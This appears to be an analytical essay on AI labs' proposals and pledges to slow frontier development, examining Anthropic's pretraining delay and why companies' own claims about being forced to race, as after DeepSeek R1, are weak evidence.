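In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company loosely modeled the idea on arms-control agreements for intermediate-range missiles. The mechanism would require the leading labs to take part and a credible way to show that they had complied.

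Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called Anthropic's offer, which depends on every lab agreeing, "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That is a fair warning about any offer that needs unanimity, but it doesn't show that this one was insincere. If Anthropic would prefer a slower industry to winning a fast one, agreement and verification would be enough, because it wouldn't want to cheat. If it would rather carry on while the others waited, only enforcement would hold it to the deal. Outsiders can't tell which is true while the other labs refuse, because Anthropic makes the same offer either way.

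Amodei's September essay, which limited any slowdown to America's lead over China, dealt with the pace of the whole industry. In *Part 2*, on 30 November, he added proposals for legislation and an account of what Anthropic had done alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes through the proposals under five headings:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
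- outside evaluators who work inside the companies with access like an employee's
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement
- pacing the frontier

As a speed limit, Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. People could study the model in the meantime.

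According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to track progress and help pace the frontier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and a base model is one that has been through pre-training only. A developer can calculate perplexity before release, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's account of why they hurried. But if the estimate that Qian cites is right, pre-training is now a small part of the two companies' computing, and a limit on perplexity wouldn't capture most of what post-training achieves.

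OpenAI has also agreed to admit some form of embedded evaluator, though Mowshowitz calls the arrangement only "somewhat embedded" in *AI #195* (2026).

### What Anthropic delayed, and what all three released

Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Amodei's November essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company had decided to require better security and alignment before training its next generation of models; no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

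If he is right about those gaps, the lead clause in Anthropic's policy may rarely apply, because a company that is never more than a few months ahead will seldom have clear evidence of a significant lead. Anthropic delayed anyway, so it went beyond what it had promised, as the April clarification allowed.

The company also barred itself from doing capabilities research for 14 days with any newly trained model that advances the frontier, though it exempted safety, security and alignment work. It held back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed to another sacrifice, the transfer of a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Riggs had worried in 2024 that competition would move resources from safety to capabilities.

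All of this is hard to check. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are ready. The best outside evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. In it, the company told investors of a delay of "more than a month" and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, a critic, believes that Anthropic delayed something. An embedded evaluator with access to the training schedule could also have confirmed the dates.

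Meanwhile, AI companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and began trading on the Nasdaq ten days later. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Google had launched its latest Gemini 4 model on 18 November, its fourth since mid-October according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

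The finding doesn't contradict the delay, because a company can delay one training run and still move twice as fast as it did last year. It does show that six weeks slows overall progress very little. The launches don't contradict the delay either, because Anthropic had already trained those models. The delay will postpone whatever the company would have sold some months into 2027, and it didn't affect customers or shareholders in November. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the essay came out, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

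The earlier decision to withhold Mythos probably set Anthropic back more. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had likely given up much of a several-month lead. The model was already finished, and rivals could use the delay to catch up.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) welcomes Amodei's essay but argues that it falls far short. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than any American lead, and so requires an agreement with China. He would pause research at once to show that the offer of an agreement was serious, then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. This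 fallback also depends on a rival, but he would seek an agreement first.

### Regulatory capture and a common rule

David Sacks, who defended Trump's repeal of the Biden order, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that suit itself and keep smaller competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, made a related charge after the November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks rules designed for labs with many lawyers would let the incumbents write them and shut out everyone else. He also complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

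The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. Auditing and risk reports cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so they do favour incumbents. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, but a company that recommends this could still gain from rules that burden the competitor just behind it. The waiting period, by contrast, would most hold back the lab with the best model. If Congress copied Anthropic's 14-day rule, which covers only models that advance the frontier, a start-up two years behind would never have to wait, and a close follower would gain time to catch up.

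Amodei had asked for binding law before November. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he wanted mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Supporting a law is a weaker sign of restraint than pausing alone, because it puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to obey too. But it is also the remedy that follows from the companies' own reasoning. A company that relaxes its standards because a competitor might have none has good reason to want the common rules that Freese recommends, at least for its American rivals.

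A statute on waiting periods would also have to specify which models advance the frontier. Anthropic decides this itself for its 14-day rule. If Congress left that decision to the companies, a lab could avoid the wait by choosing tests on which its newest model scored just below a rival's.

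## Why a competitor's own account is weak evidence

A rule or promise that depends on whether a release made competitors hurry needs evidence about those competitors, and the easiest evidence to find is usually their own statements. A competitor's statement is weaker evidence if the competitor would probably have made it even if it were false. A short calculation shows why, using invented numbers because nobody has measured the real ones.

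### The arithmetic of a claim

Lab A releases a model, lab B launches its own three weeks later, and B's chief executive says that A forced B to hurry. Calculating whether B launched earlier than it would have without A's release tests only the weakest part of her claim, that A provoked B.

Before she speaks, an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that A provoked B. If A did, there is a 90% chance she would say so. If A didn't, there is still a 60% chance she would say so, because the explanation is convenient and hard to disprove.

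In a hundred such cases, A would have provoked B in 30, and B would say so in 27 of those. B would make the same claim in 42 of the other 70. The claim would therefore be true in 27 of the 69 cases where B makes it, or about 39%. Hearing it from the chief executive raises an outsider's estimate that A provoked B from 30% to about 39%.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean the claim carried no information, and 1.5 is not far above that. An outsider who began at 50% would move to 60%, and one who began at 80% would move to 86%.

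The ratio depends much more on the 0.6 than on the 0.9. If B always made the claim when A had provoked it, the estimate would rise only to 42%, whereas it would rise to 79% if B made the claim just 10% of the time when A had not provoked it.

Suppose the outsider hasn't heard the claim but has seen B's internal calendar, which shows that B moved its launch from June to March a few days after A's release. A provoked company would leave such a record with probability 0.6, since some would hurry without rewriting a calendar. An unprovoked one would leave it with probability 0.1, since companies sometimes move launches for their own reasons. The ratio is 6, so the outsider's estimate that A provoked B rises from 30% to about 72%. The outsider is less likely to see this record than to hear the claim, but the record is much better evidence because it seldom exists unless A provoked B.

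Next, B's finance chief and its head of research both repeat the chief executive's line. Companies usually agree on a line before a launch, and once the chief executive has used it, her colleagues will repeat it whether or not it is true. Their remarks therefore have a ratio of 1, and the estimate stays at 39%. Ten newspapers that quote the same interview also add nothing. If the three executives had reached their views separately, and each remark were as informative as the first, the outsider could multiply the odds by 1.5 three times and reach about 59%. The head of research would also add something if she had spoken before the company settled on its line or mentioned a fact that the others left out.

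### What each audience rewards

The chief executive might make a false claim because her audience rewards it, and different audiences reward different stories.

A company's leader may want her staff to work weekends and drop projects they care about, and a threat from a rival is a more rousing reason than a loan that depends on a launch date. Staff who joined for the company's safety work may also accept a short testing period more readily if they think the rival caused it. Job candidates, however, would probably rather join a company that leads than one that reacts.

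Investors could give B a reason to claim either that it had to respond to A or that it acted independently. If B is asking them for money to buy chips, it helps to say that A's spending leaves it no choice, but if B is about to sell shares to the public, it would rather appear to be following its own plan.

AI companies will tell a government deciding whether to loosen its rules that rivals are forcing the pace. If the same government is investigating whether B skipped safety tests, B's lawyers may advise the company not to admit that it hurried. Customers also tend to reward denial, since a rushed product sounds badly tested. OpenAI's Fidji Simo played down the effect of Gemini 3 to reporters at a product launch, ten days after Sam Altman had declared a code red to staff.

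Denials are therefore also weak evidence. Suppose that at a launch-day briefing B would deny any influence with probability 0.8 if A had provoked it and 0.95 if A hadn't. The denial should then lower the outsider's estimate that A provoked B from 30% to about 27%. Someone who already thinks A is reckless may cite B's remark to staff, while A's defenders cite B's denial to reporters, but B would probably have made both statements whether or not A had provoked it.

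### Costless messages and costly acts

B's chief executive risks almost nothing by telling a reporter that A forced B to launch. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning that the speaker faces no direct penalty for lying. Cheap talk can still be informative, and Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from it.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both, knowing that the sender would prefer a somewhat different action from the one that is best for the receiver. Crawford and Sobel found that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender never reports the exact truth, only a range that contains it.

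Suppose everybody knows that A's release sped B up by zero to ten months, with every length equally likely, but only B knows the true figure. An analyst wants to estimate it accurately. B wants the estimate to be one month too high, because a bigger push from A makes B's hurry easier to excuse. If the analyst took B's figures literally, B would add a month. The analyst would learn to subtract one, B would then add two, and B's exact figures would soon be uninformative.

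B can still usefully say "a little" or "a lot", as long as the dividing line is three months. An analyst who hears "a little" guesses 1.5 months, the middle of the range from zero to three. One who hears "a lot" guesses 6.5. If the truth is exactly three months, B wants the analyst to believe four, which is equally far from both guesses, so B doesn't mind which it says. Below three months B does better with "a little", and above three months with "a lot", so B has no reason to lie about which side of the line the truth is on.

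The more B wants to exaggerate, the less the analyst learns. If B wanted to add two months, the dividing line would have to fall at one month, and "a lot" would cover everything from one month to ten. If B wanted to add two and a half months or more, it would say "a lot" whatever the truth was, and the analyst would learn nothing. This is an example of Crawford and Sobel's conclusion that messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike. B's preferences are closer to those of its own engineers, who need the right date to finish on time, than to those of a reporter asking who is to blame.

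The analyst in this example knows exactly how much B wants to exaggerate. Real outsiders often don't know whether B is exaggerating or playing things down, because they can't tell which audience it has in mind. But people are also more honest than the theory predicts. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) cites experiments in which senders revealed more than they would be expected to if lying had no downside for them, and others that suggest people dislike lying itself.

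Kartik's own model covers the many cases in which lying is possible but has a downside for the speaker. An audit may expose the lie, someone may have to spend time falsifying the figures, or the speaker may feel bad about it. He finds that senders still exaggerate almost always, though less as the downside grows. Listeners expect this and correct for it, so on average they aren't fooled. But the correction puts honest speakers at a disadvantage. If companies routinely say "forced" when they mean "a few weeks earlier", then a company that truthfully says "a few weeks earlier" will sound as though nothing happened.

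Kartik also points out that manipulating reported earnings may be costly for a firm, while explaining them is free. A similar difference applies to the prospectus in which Anthropic told investors that it had delayed its next training run by more than a month. Court records, staff and chip invoices could all expose a false figure. It would be much harder to prove that the company had given the wrong reason, so the stated length of the delay is more credible than the stated motive.

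An action can be better evidence than a remark if it would cost the company more when its story is false than when it is true. During the code red, OpenAI postponed its plans for advertising, which it presumably expected to bring in money. A company that wasn't worried about Gemini 3 would have had little reason to do that, so the postponement is better evidence of alarm than the wording of the memo. A lavish launch party would be very weak evidence, because it costs the same whether or not the company is alarmed.

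Even a costly act may show only that a company was in a hurry, not why. If company B pays a supplier extra to deliver its chips a month early, outsiders can be fairly sure that B wants them soon. B might want them because of its rival, A, or because a lender insisted on a good model by the end of March.

### Honest mistakes

The chief executive's claim can be weak evidence even if she is honest. If she would sincerely blame A in many of the cases where A had no effect, those mistakes raise the 0.6 just as much as lies would.

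Shergill, Bays and colleagues, in *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), tested an everyday version of this mistake, the fight in which two children each insist that the other hit harder. They studied six pairs of people, using a device that could press on a finger and measure force. A motor first pressed on one person's left index finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of a 25-gram object. That person then pressed on the partner's finger for three seconds, the partner pressed back, and they kept taking turns. The researchers told both people to apply the same force they had just felt, but neither knew the other's instructions.

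The forces rose in every pair, by an average of 38% per turn and 3.2 newtons over eight turns, although everyone was trying to keep them level.

To find out why, the researchers tested another 12 people one at a time. A motor pressed on a person's left finger, and the person had to reproduce the force on the same finger. When people pressed directly with the other hand, they consistently used too much force. When they used a joystick that controlled the motor, they were much more accurate. The researchers concluded that the brain predicts the effects of the body's own movements and weakens the resulting sensation, so a force people make themselves feels only about half as strong as the same force from outside.

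Later work supports the perceptual finding better than the escalation. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, a mathematical study of the effect, also describes people pressing too hard with the other hand but not with a joystick or slider. But Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016), in *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, found that escalation doesn't continue indefinitely. Their exchanges started at 2 to 10 newtons, compared with 0.25 in the earlier experiment. In 16 pairs separated by a curtain, the forces settled at a moderate level, because people who feel and return a force with the same finger press too hard when the force is small and too lightly when it is large.

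Takagi and colleagues also seated 15 pairs face to face, and 22 of those 30 people returned much less force than they received, so the forces quickly died away. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that the partner's gaze may have mattered.

None of these percentages applies to launch schedules, but the 2003 experiment clearly shows how two people can both follow a fair rule, report honestly, and have grounds for thinking the other is escalating. Companies similarly notice different things about their own launches and their rivals'. B's staff watched their own launch come together over eight months, so it seems gradual and planned to them, while A's launch arrived in a single morning. B may easily feel A's launch as a blow and its own as ordinary work.

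Research on quarrels is more relevant here because it examines people's accounts of events rather than their sensations. Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman (1990), in *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict*, asked people to write about a time when somebody had angered them and a time when they had angered somebody else. As perpetrators, people tended to present their actions as understandable, and as an isolated incident with no lasting effects. As victims, they tended to describe the other person's behaviour as arbitrary or pointless, and as part of a longer history of harm.

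The researchers suggested that a victim may hold back anger through several provocations before reacting. The perpetrator notices only the last one and thinks the reaction is out of proportion. Similarly, if B put up with four of A's launches and hurried its own work in response to the fifth, B might say that A had been pushing it for two years, while A saw an ordinary product release and an overreaction. Both could be sincere. The fifth launch might also have had little effect without the other four. In that case, B would be wrong to say that this release forced it to respond, even if A's conduct as a whole did provoke it.

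In the 1990 study, victims and perpetrators described different incidents, and people may simply remember the quarrels that show them in a good light. Stillwell and Baumeister (1997), in *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories*, removed this problem by giving everyone the same story. Participants read it while identifying with either the victim or the perpetrator, then retold it in their own words. In one study they retold it again three to five days later, and in another the researchers asked some of them to be as accurate as possible. In all three studies, victims and perpetrators distorted the story to about the same extent, so an outsider shouldn't assume the injured party's version is more reliable.

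The difference between victims' and perpetrators' accounts appears early in life. In *Being Hurt and Hurting Others* (Wainryb, Brehl and Matwin, 2005), 112 children and teenagers, from preschool to tenth grade, each told one story about hurting somebody and one about getting hurt. The two kinds of story were equally long and detailed and described similar behaviour, but they differed significantly on several measures. Since the same children told both, the difference can't come from victims and perpetrators being different sorts of people.

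These studies concern private quarrels. Unlike an angry friend, a company keeps minutes and has employees who can correct each other. But the person who talks to the reporter is still recalling a tense period from one side, and in a large company she may know only what her deputies told her.

Her account also depends on what B would have done without A's launch, which nobody could observe. She knows how she felt on the morning of the launch and what she ordered that afternoon, but she can only guess whether B would otherwise have waited until June. A big customer might have demanded the model in April. Her report of her fear therefore deserves more trust than her report of its consequences.

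### Disputed starting points

Two labs that remembered events perfectly and had no wish to flatter themselves could still disagree about who provoked whom, because they might start their accounts at different moves. *Pragmatics of human communication* (1967), by Paul Watzlawick, Janet Beavin and Don Jackson, uses the term "punctuation" for how people divide a continuous exchange into causes and responses.

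In the book's example, which Krimpedia's *Discrepant punctuation* reproduces, a husband says he withdraws because his wife nags, and she says she nags because he withdraws. If their actions are numbered in order, with hers odd and his even, he sees action 2 as a reply to action 1, action 4 as a reply to action 3, and so on. She sees action 3 as a reply to action 2. Each of them describes the order of events correctly but leaves out their own part in causing the other's next action.

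The book also quotes an older joke about a laboratory rat who claims to have trained his experimenter, because the experimenter gives him food whenever he presses the lever. The experimenter would describe the same events as training the rat. The order of events can't settle who is right, but most people accept the experimenter's version because they know who built the cage and planned the experiment. It would also help to know what A and B had each planned in advance.

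Suppose labs A and B take turns launching products, with A going first. After the fourth launch, B can say it was responding to the third, and A can say the third was a response to the second. Both causal claims may be true, if each launch brought the next one forward. A lab is wrong only if it presents the launch where its account starts as the beginning of the race. The philosopher C. E. M. Joad described the security dilemma in much the same way in 1939, with each nation citing its neighbours' weapons as the reason for its own.

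Because launches are so frequent, a company can nearly always find a rival's move to point to. Suppose, again with invented figures, that B has three competitors and that each releases six models a year on random dates. Even if B chose its own launch date at random, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one competitor had released something in the previous three weeks. So a rival's launch shortly before B's gives almost no support to B's claim.

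Watzlawick and his co-authors thought that couples stayed stuck mainly because they couldn't discuss the pattern itself. But comparing their versions may not be enough to reconcile rival labs. *Trying to reconcile when we don’t see eye to eye*, a doctoral thesis on victims and offenders, found that their accounts diverge in self-serving ways and suggests that "talking it out" may not undo the damage this does to reconciliation. Two labs are likely to find such a discussion even harder, because each would have to show the other its plans.

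### Rivals that stay silent

An outsider who adds up companies' claims that they were forced to respond, to find out how much A's release accelerated the industry, will also miss companies that sped up but had nothing to gain by saying so.

Suppose company A has four competitors. A's release made B launch two weeks early, and B says so. It made C launch three months early, but C is about to sell shares and tells investors that it is following its own road map. D's schedule didn't change, but D is lobbying against a testing law and says that A left it no choice. E wasn't affected and says nothing. Someone who relies on these statements will conclude that A's release sped up B and D, when it actually sped up B and C. They will get the number of companies right but miss the largest effect.

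If a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner, as reported, then OpenAI was in C's position in November 2022, because it didn't mention Anthropic at the launch.

An outsider can learn more from a company's silence when the company had more to gain by speaking. In the first calculation, B was eager to blame A, and would stay quiet with probability only 0.1 if A had provoked it and 0.4 if A hadn't. If B stays quiet, the estimate falls from 30% to about 10%, a much larger change than the claim would have produced. A company like C would name A with probability only 0.1 if A had provoked it and 0.05 if A hadn't, so its silence lowers the estimate only from 30% to about 29%.

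Some companies stay silent because they don't know that A influenced them. A's success might persuade an investment fund to put more money into all AI companies, including C, which then orders more chips. C's managers would truthfully say that they ordered the chips because they could afford to. Riggs worried about a similarly hidden effect, the loss of chips and staff that a more secure OpenAI might have given to alignment.

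If A's rivals have reason to keep quiet, a lack of complaints from them after a launch is also almost no evidence that A didn't advance the frontier in the effect-based sense. A might still cite it as proof in its own defense.

### When a self-report deserves weight

One could object that this asks too much. Nobody outside B attended the meeting where B chose its launch date. For some decisions, the participants' accounts are the only evidence that will ever exist, and a historian who refused to use them would have little to work with. Memos and leaked recordings are also self-reports of a kind, since they contain what people at the company chose to say.

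A likelihood ratio of 1.5 is still more than 1, so an outsider with nothing better should use the claim. But when a claim is the only evidence, outsiders must often conclude that they don't know, which is a weak basis for deciding that A broke a promise. Some self-reports have ratios well above 1.5, and outsiders can often recognise them.

People rightly give more weight to a statement that harms the person making it. Suppose B has told regulators for months that A forced it to cut its testing. Then B's head of safety says in an interview that B decided to cut the testing in January, before A released anything. She gains nothing by saying this and may lose her job. Perhaps one person in five would say it if it were true, and one in fifty if it were false. Her statement would then be ten times as likely if true, and would raise a 30% suspicion that B had already decided to cut the testing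 to about 81%.

It can be hard to tell which statements are against the speaker's interest, because that depends on what the speaker stood to lose with the people listening. "We panicked when A launched" sounds like an embarrassing confession, but it can also serve as an excuse to a regulator or an argument for spending to a reluctant board. When Altman said that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's figures less than the company feared, he admitted that OpenAI had misjudged the threat, but he also reassured investors.

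Private records deserve weight when people wrote them to get work done. An engineer who reads a launch calendar needs the true date, and the manager who wrote it wants her to have it, so their interests are close, which makes messages informative in Crawford and Sobel's model. The record should also predate any argument about blame. A memo to thousands of employees may deserve less weight, because its writer wants to motivate them and can expect it to leak. The code red memos are good evidence that managers wanted their staff to treat the threat as urgent, and somewhat weaker evidence of how urgent the managers thought it was.

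Details make a company's account more credible if somebody could check them. "A left us no choice" is almost impossible to refute, but a reporter could call several people to check "We moved the launch from 12 June to 22 March at a meeting on 3 March, and told our outside testers the next day." Fewer companies would risk inventing the second statement, because getting caught could embarrass them badly. They could invent details that nobody can check, such as how the room felt when the news came in, without that risk.

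Some evidence is even stronger because a company in a different position couldn't produce it at all. *Signaling Games* (2007), a reference article, describes models in which each type of sender has a signal that no other type can send. A reliably dated calendar showing that a launch was moved comes close to this, since a company that never moved its launch wouldn't have one.

Economists have argued that in such models an outsider can learn from the sender's silence. If B could easily prove that A had caused it to move its launch by three months, it would do so, so an outsider can infer from its refusal that the effect was smaller or didn't exist. The inference is weaker for real AI companies, because competitors could also learn from a launch calendar when the next model is due. B might refuse to show it to a reporter for that reason alone, but it would have much less reason to refuse an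 auditor who had agreed to keep it secret.

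## Checking a claim against other evidence

Suppose lab B says lab A's release forced it to launch early, but won't share its launch calendar. Outsiders can still compare the claim with dates, spending and public records. This evidence mostly helps them judge whether A's release made B speed up, because they can seldom tell what alternatives B had. Five tests are worth running, and most are better at refuting a claim than at confirming it.

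### The five tests

Lead time is the easiest thing to check. Suppose A releases its model on 1 March and B launches a newly trained one on 22 March. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on how labs with few chips compete, allows about three months for a training run, even for a lab that already knows how to copy its rival's methods. B must therefore have begun training well before A's release, which can have affected only the launch date, the price or the last few weeks of work. Lead time should be counted from when B first learned of A's plans, which may have been well before 1 March. The test can't confirm much, because any model B launches from June onwards passes it, including models B would have launched anyway.

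To find out whether a schedule changed, outsiders need a date that B committed to before A's release. If B told customers in February to expect the model in June and then launched it in March, its plan changed, though A may not be the cause. If B had promised 22 March all along and met that date, A probably didn't bring the launch forward, unless B is usually late. Suppose B's last four launches came three, six, five and six weeks after the promised day, an average of five. A launch on the promised day is five weeks earlier than B's record would suggest, and A may be the reason. Companies rarely publish exact dates, and one that promises a model "in the coming weeks" can speed up or delay the launch without anyone noticing.

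Outsiders can also compare developers. Suppose B and C compete with A for the same customers, D and E sell to a different market, and all four used to release a model every six months. After A's release, B and C take four months to release their next model, and D and E take five. The month that D and E gained reflects something that sped up the whole industry, so A's release explains about one of the two months that B and C gained. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed pace by the same amount and A's release didn't affect D and E. If D and E sped up because B did, the comparison makes A's effect look too small.

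One early launch may not mean that a company is releasing models faster overall. Suppose B planned launches for June, September and December, and A's release led it to launch in April instead of June. If B's next models still come out in September and December, B moved only one date. If they come out in July and October, B is two months ahead of its plan but still launches every three months. B's pace has risen only if the gaps between launches shrink, for example to two months. An outsider has to wait most of a year to tell these cases apart, and by then other rivals will have released models too.

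Documents can show the reasons people gave each other before anyone was arguing about blame. In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training AI models. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI, and Microsoft invested $1 billion the next month. The email became public only in 2024, as an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google. It is strong evidence that Google's progress influenced the investment, but Scott was worried about years of Google's work, and the email doesn't identify any single release as the trigger.

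Contracts and company filings are better evidence of when a company made a decision than of why. A contract shows that the company had decided by the date it signed. American public companies must also report large leases they have signed that haven't yet begun, which can reveal that a company committed to a data centre before a rival's launch. Court exhibits may be good evidence of motives, but lawyers choose them to win a case, and they often become public years later.

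### Who cited DeepSeek R1, and for what

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1 that anybody could download. The alarm came a week later, when DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps over the weekend and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value on Monday 27 January. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and makes podcasts on AI risk, calls this the biggest one-day loss in US stock market history.

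People with very different aims cited R1:

- David Sacks used it to defend the repeal of Biden's order on AI. Later that year, in Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, he said that since DeepSeek's launch America was "only maybe three to six months ahead".
- Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, called it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into spending heavily on science.
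- Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was among those who said that the export controls had failed. His solution was to sell China more Nvidia chips.
- Dario Amodei argued in an essay that R1 made the export controls more important.
- Sam Altman said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward.
- Baidu cited DeepSeek as a reason for publishing the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 model.

Sacks's remark is the easiest to check. The repeal came on the day of R1's release, and the Republican Party's platform had promised it since the previous July, so R1 can't have prompted it. Sacks could answer that he never called R1 the cause, only proof that Trump had been right, but R1 is poor evidence of that. The order's main duty for developers was to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, and its speculative guess for o1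 is ten times that. If these figures are roughly right, an American company could have built either model without reaching the threshold.

According to 80,000 Hours, Sacks has also said that "every month counts" in the race with China, yet as an official he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. Transformer reports his reply that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. That policy is coherent, but someone who really thought the United States couldn't spare a month would probably hesitate to sell its rival chips.

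### Spending plans from the same month

Three American companies announced or joined very large building plans in January 2025, but the dates don't support the idea that these plans were a response to R1. The table uses Epoch AI's dates for the models.

| Date | What happened | Distance from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI unveils its o3 models without releasing them | 31 days before |
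| 3 January 2025 | Microsoft says it will spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year | 17 days before |
| 17 January | Altman says o3-mini is finished and due in a couple of weeks | 3 days before |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1; Trump revokes Biden's order | – |
| 21 January | OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years | 1 day after |
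| 24 January | Meta says it will invest $60–65 billion in 2025 | 4 days after |
| 27 January | Nvidia's shares collapse; Altman promises to bring releases forward | 7 days after |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini | 11 days after |
| 17 February | xAI releases Grok 3 | 28 days after |
| 24 February | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 days after |
| 16 April | OpenAI releases o3 | 86 days after |

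Microsoft published its plan before R1 was released. Stargate's partners announced theirs a day after the release, but builders were already at work on the first site in Texas, and a $500 billion project takes more than a day to negotiate. R1 could have affected only Meta's figure. But Meta had told investors in October to expect significant growth in spending in 2025, and it was due to report its annual results on 29 January, when it would normally give a forecast. At most, Meta might have raised the figure slightly in the last few days before announcing it.

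R1 could also have pushed spending down. The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* explains that the stock market fell because R1 seemed to undermine the assumption that better AI needs ever more computing power. Managers who had just announced record spending therefore had to defend it. In April Meta raised its spending range to $64–72 billion, citing extra data centres and more expensive hardware. Anyone who believes R1 set off the spending boom has to explain why the clearest immediate pressure was to spend less.

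### Altman's promise to hurry

The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* quotes Altman's post of 27 January, in which he called it "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and promised that "we will pull up some releases". TweakTown's *OpenAI CEO calls DeepSeek R1 'impressive'* includes a later passage, where he said OpenAI was mostly excited to continue with its research roadmap. So Altman described a small, ordinary competitive reaction and didn't claim that DeepSeek had forced OpenAI to do anything.

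Altman didn't say which releases he meant. BGR, a technology news site, guessed that they had something to do with o3. OpenAI had said in December that it planned to launch o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper version, around the end of January and the full o3 shortly afterwards. On 17 January Altman said o3-mini would launch in a couple of weeks, and OpenAI released it exactly two weeks later. That matched the schedule OpenAI had set before R1, so R1 sped up the release only if it would otherwise have been late. The full o3 was, if anything, delayed. In February Altman briefly dropped the plan to release it separately, and it didn't come out until mid-April.

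OpenAI may have hurried a different product, deep research, which searches the web and writes reports. It launched the tool six days after the post but hadn't published a date for it, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI brought the launch forward. Altman's promise was vague enough that almost any launch in the next few months would have seemed to fulfil it.

R1 more plausibly changed the terms on which OpenAI offered its models. OpenAI had limited its reasoning models to paying customers. On 23 January, three days after DeepSeek made its reasoning model free, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini. OpenAI could have decided this in three days, but it might already have planned to.

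### What may have changed after R1

The evidence from the other labs' launches is similar. Neither xAI nor Anthropic could have trained a new model in the four or five weeks between R1's release and their own launches, but both had time to adjust the last stages of training, and both released models with a reasoning mode. DeepSeek had also shown an early version of R1 in November 2024, so an attentive lab would have had two more months' notice. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had promised Grok 3 by the end of 2024, so it was already late, though R1 may have prevented a longer delay. Anthropic hadn't published a release date.

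Comparing developers is of limited use because every major lab knew about R1, but the labs did respond differently on open weights. Several Chinese labs followed DeepSeek's example. On 31 January Altman wrote that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and in August OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-120b. His admission is stronger evidence than most because it made his company look bad. But Meta, which had been the leading American champion of open models, was reportedly considering closed ones, and by April 2026 Alibaba seemed to be moving the same way. R1 probably put pressure on Baidu and OpenAI that they would otherwise have felt later or not at all. It didn't permanently turn the whole industry towards open models, and publishing weights is different from moving faster.

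The persistence test shows no rise in pace at the frontier. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 146.8 for o3 in April 2025, or about 1.7 points a month. They then rose to 154.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, or about one point a month. These scores have margins of error of a few points, and the earlier period includes the sudden gains from the first reasoning models. Progress might also have been even slower without R1. But the scores show no sign of the faster progress we should expect if R1 made American labs race.

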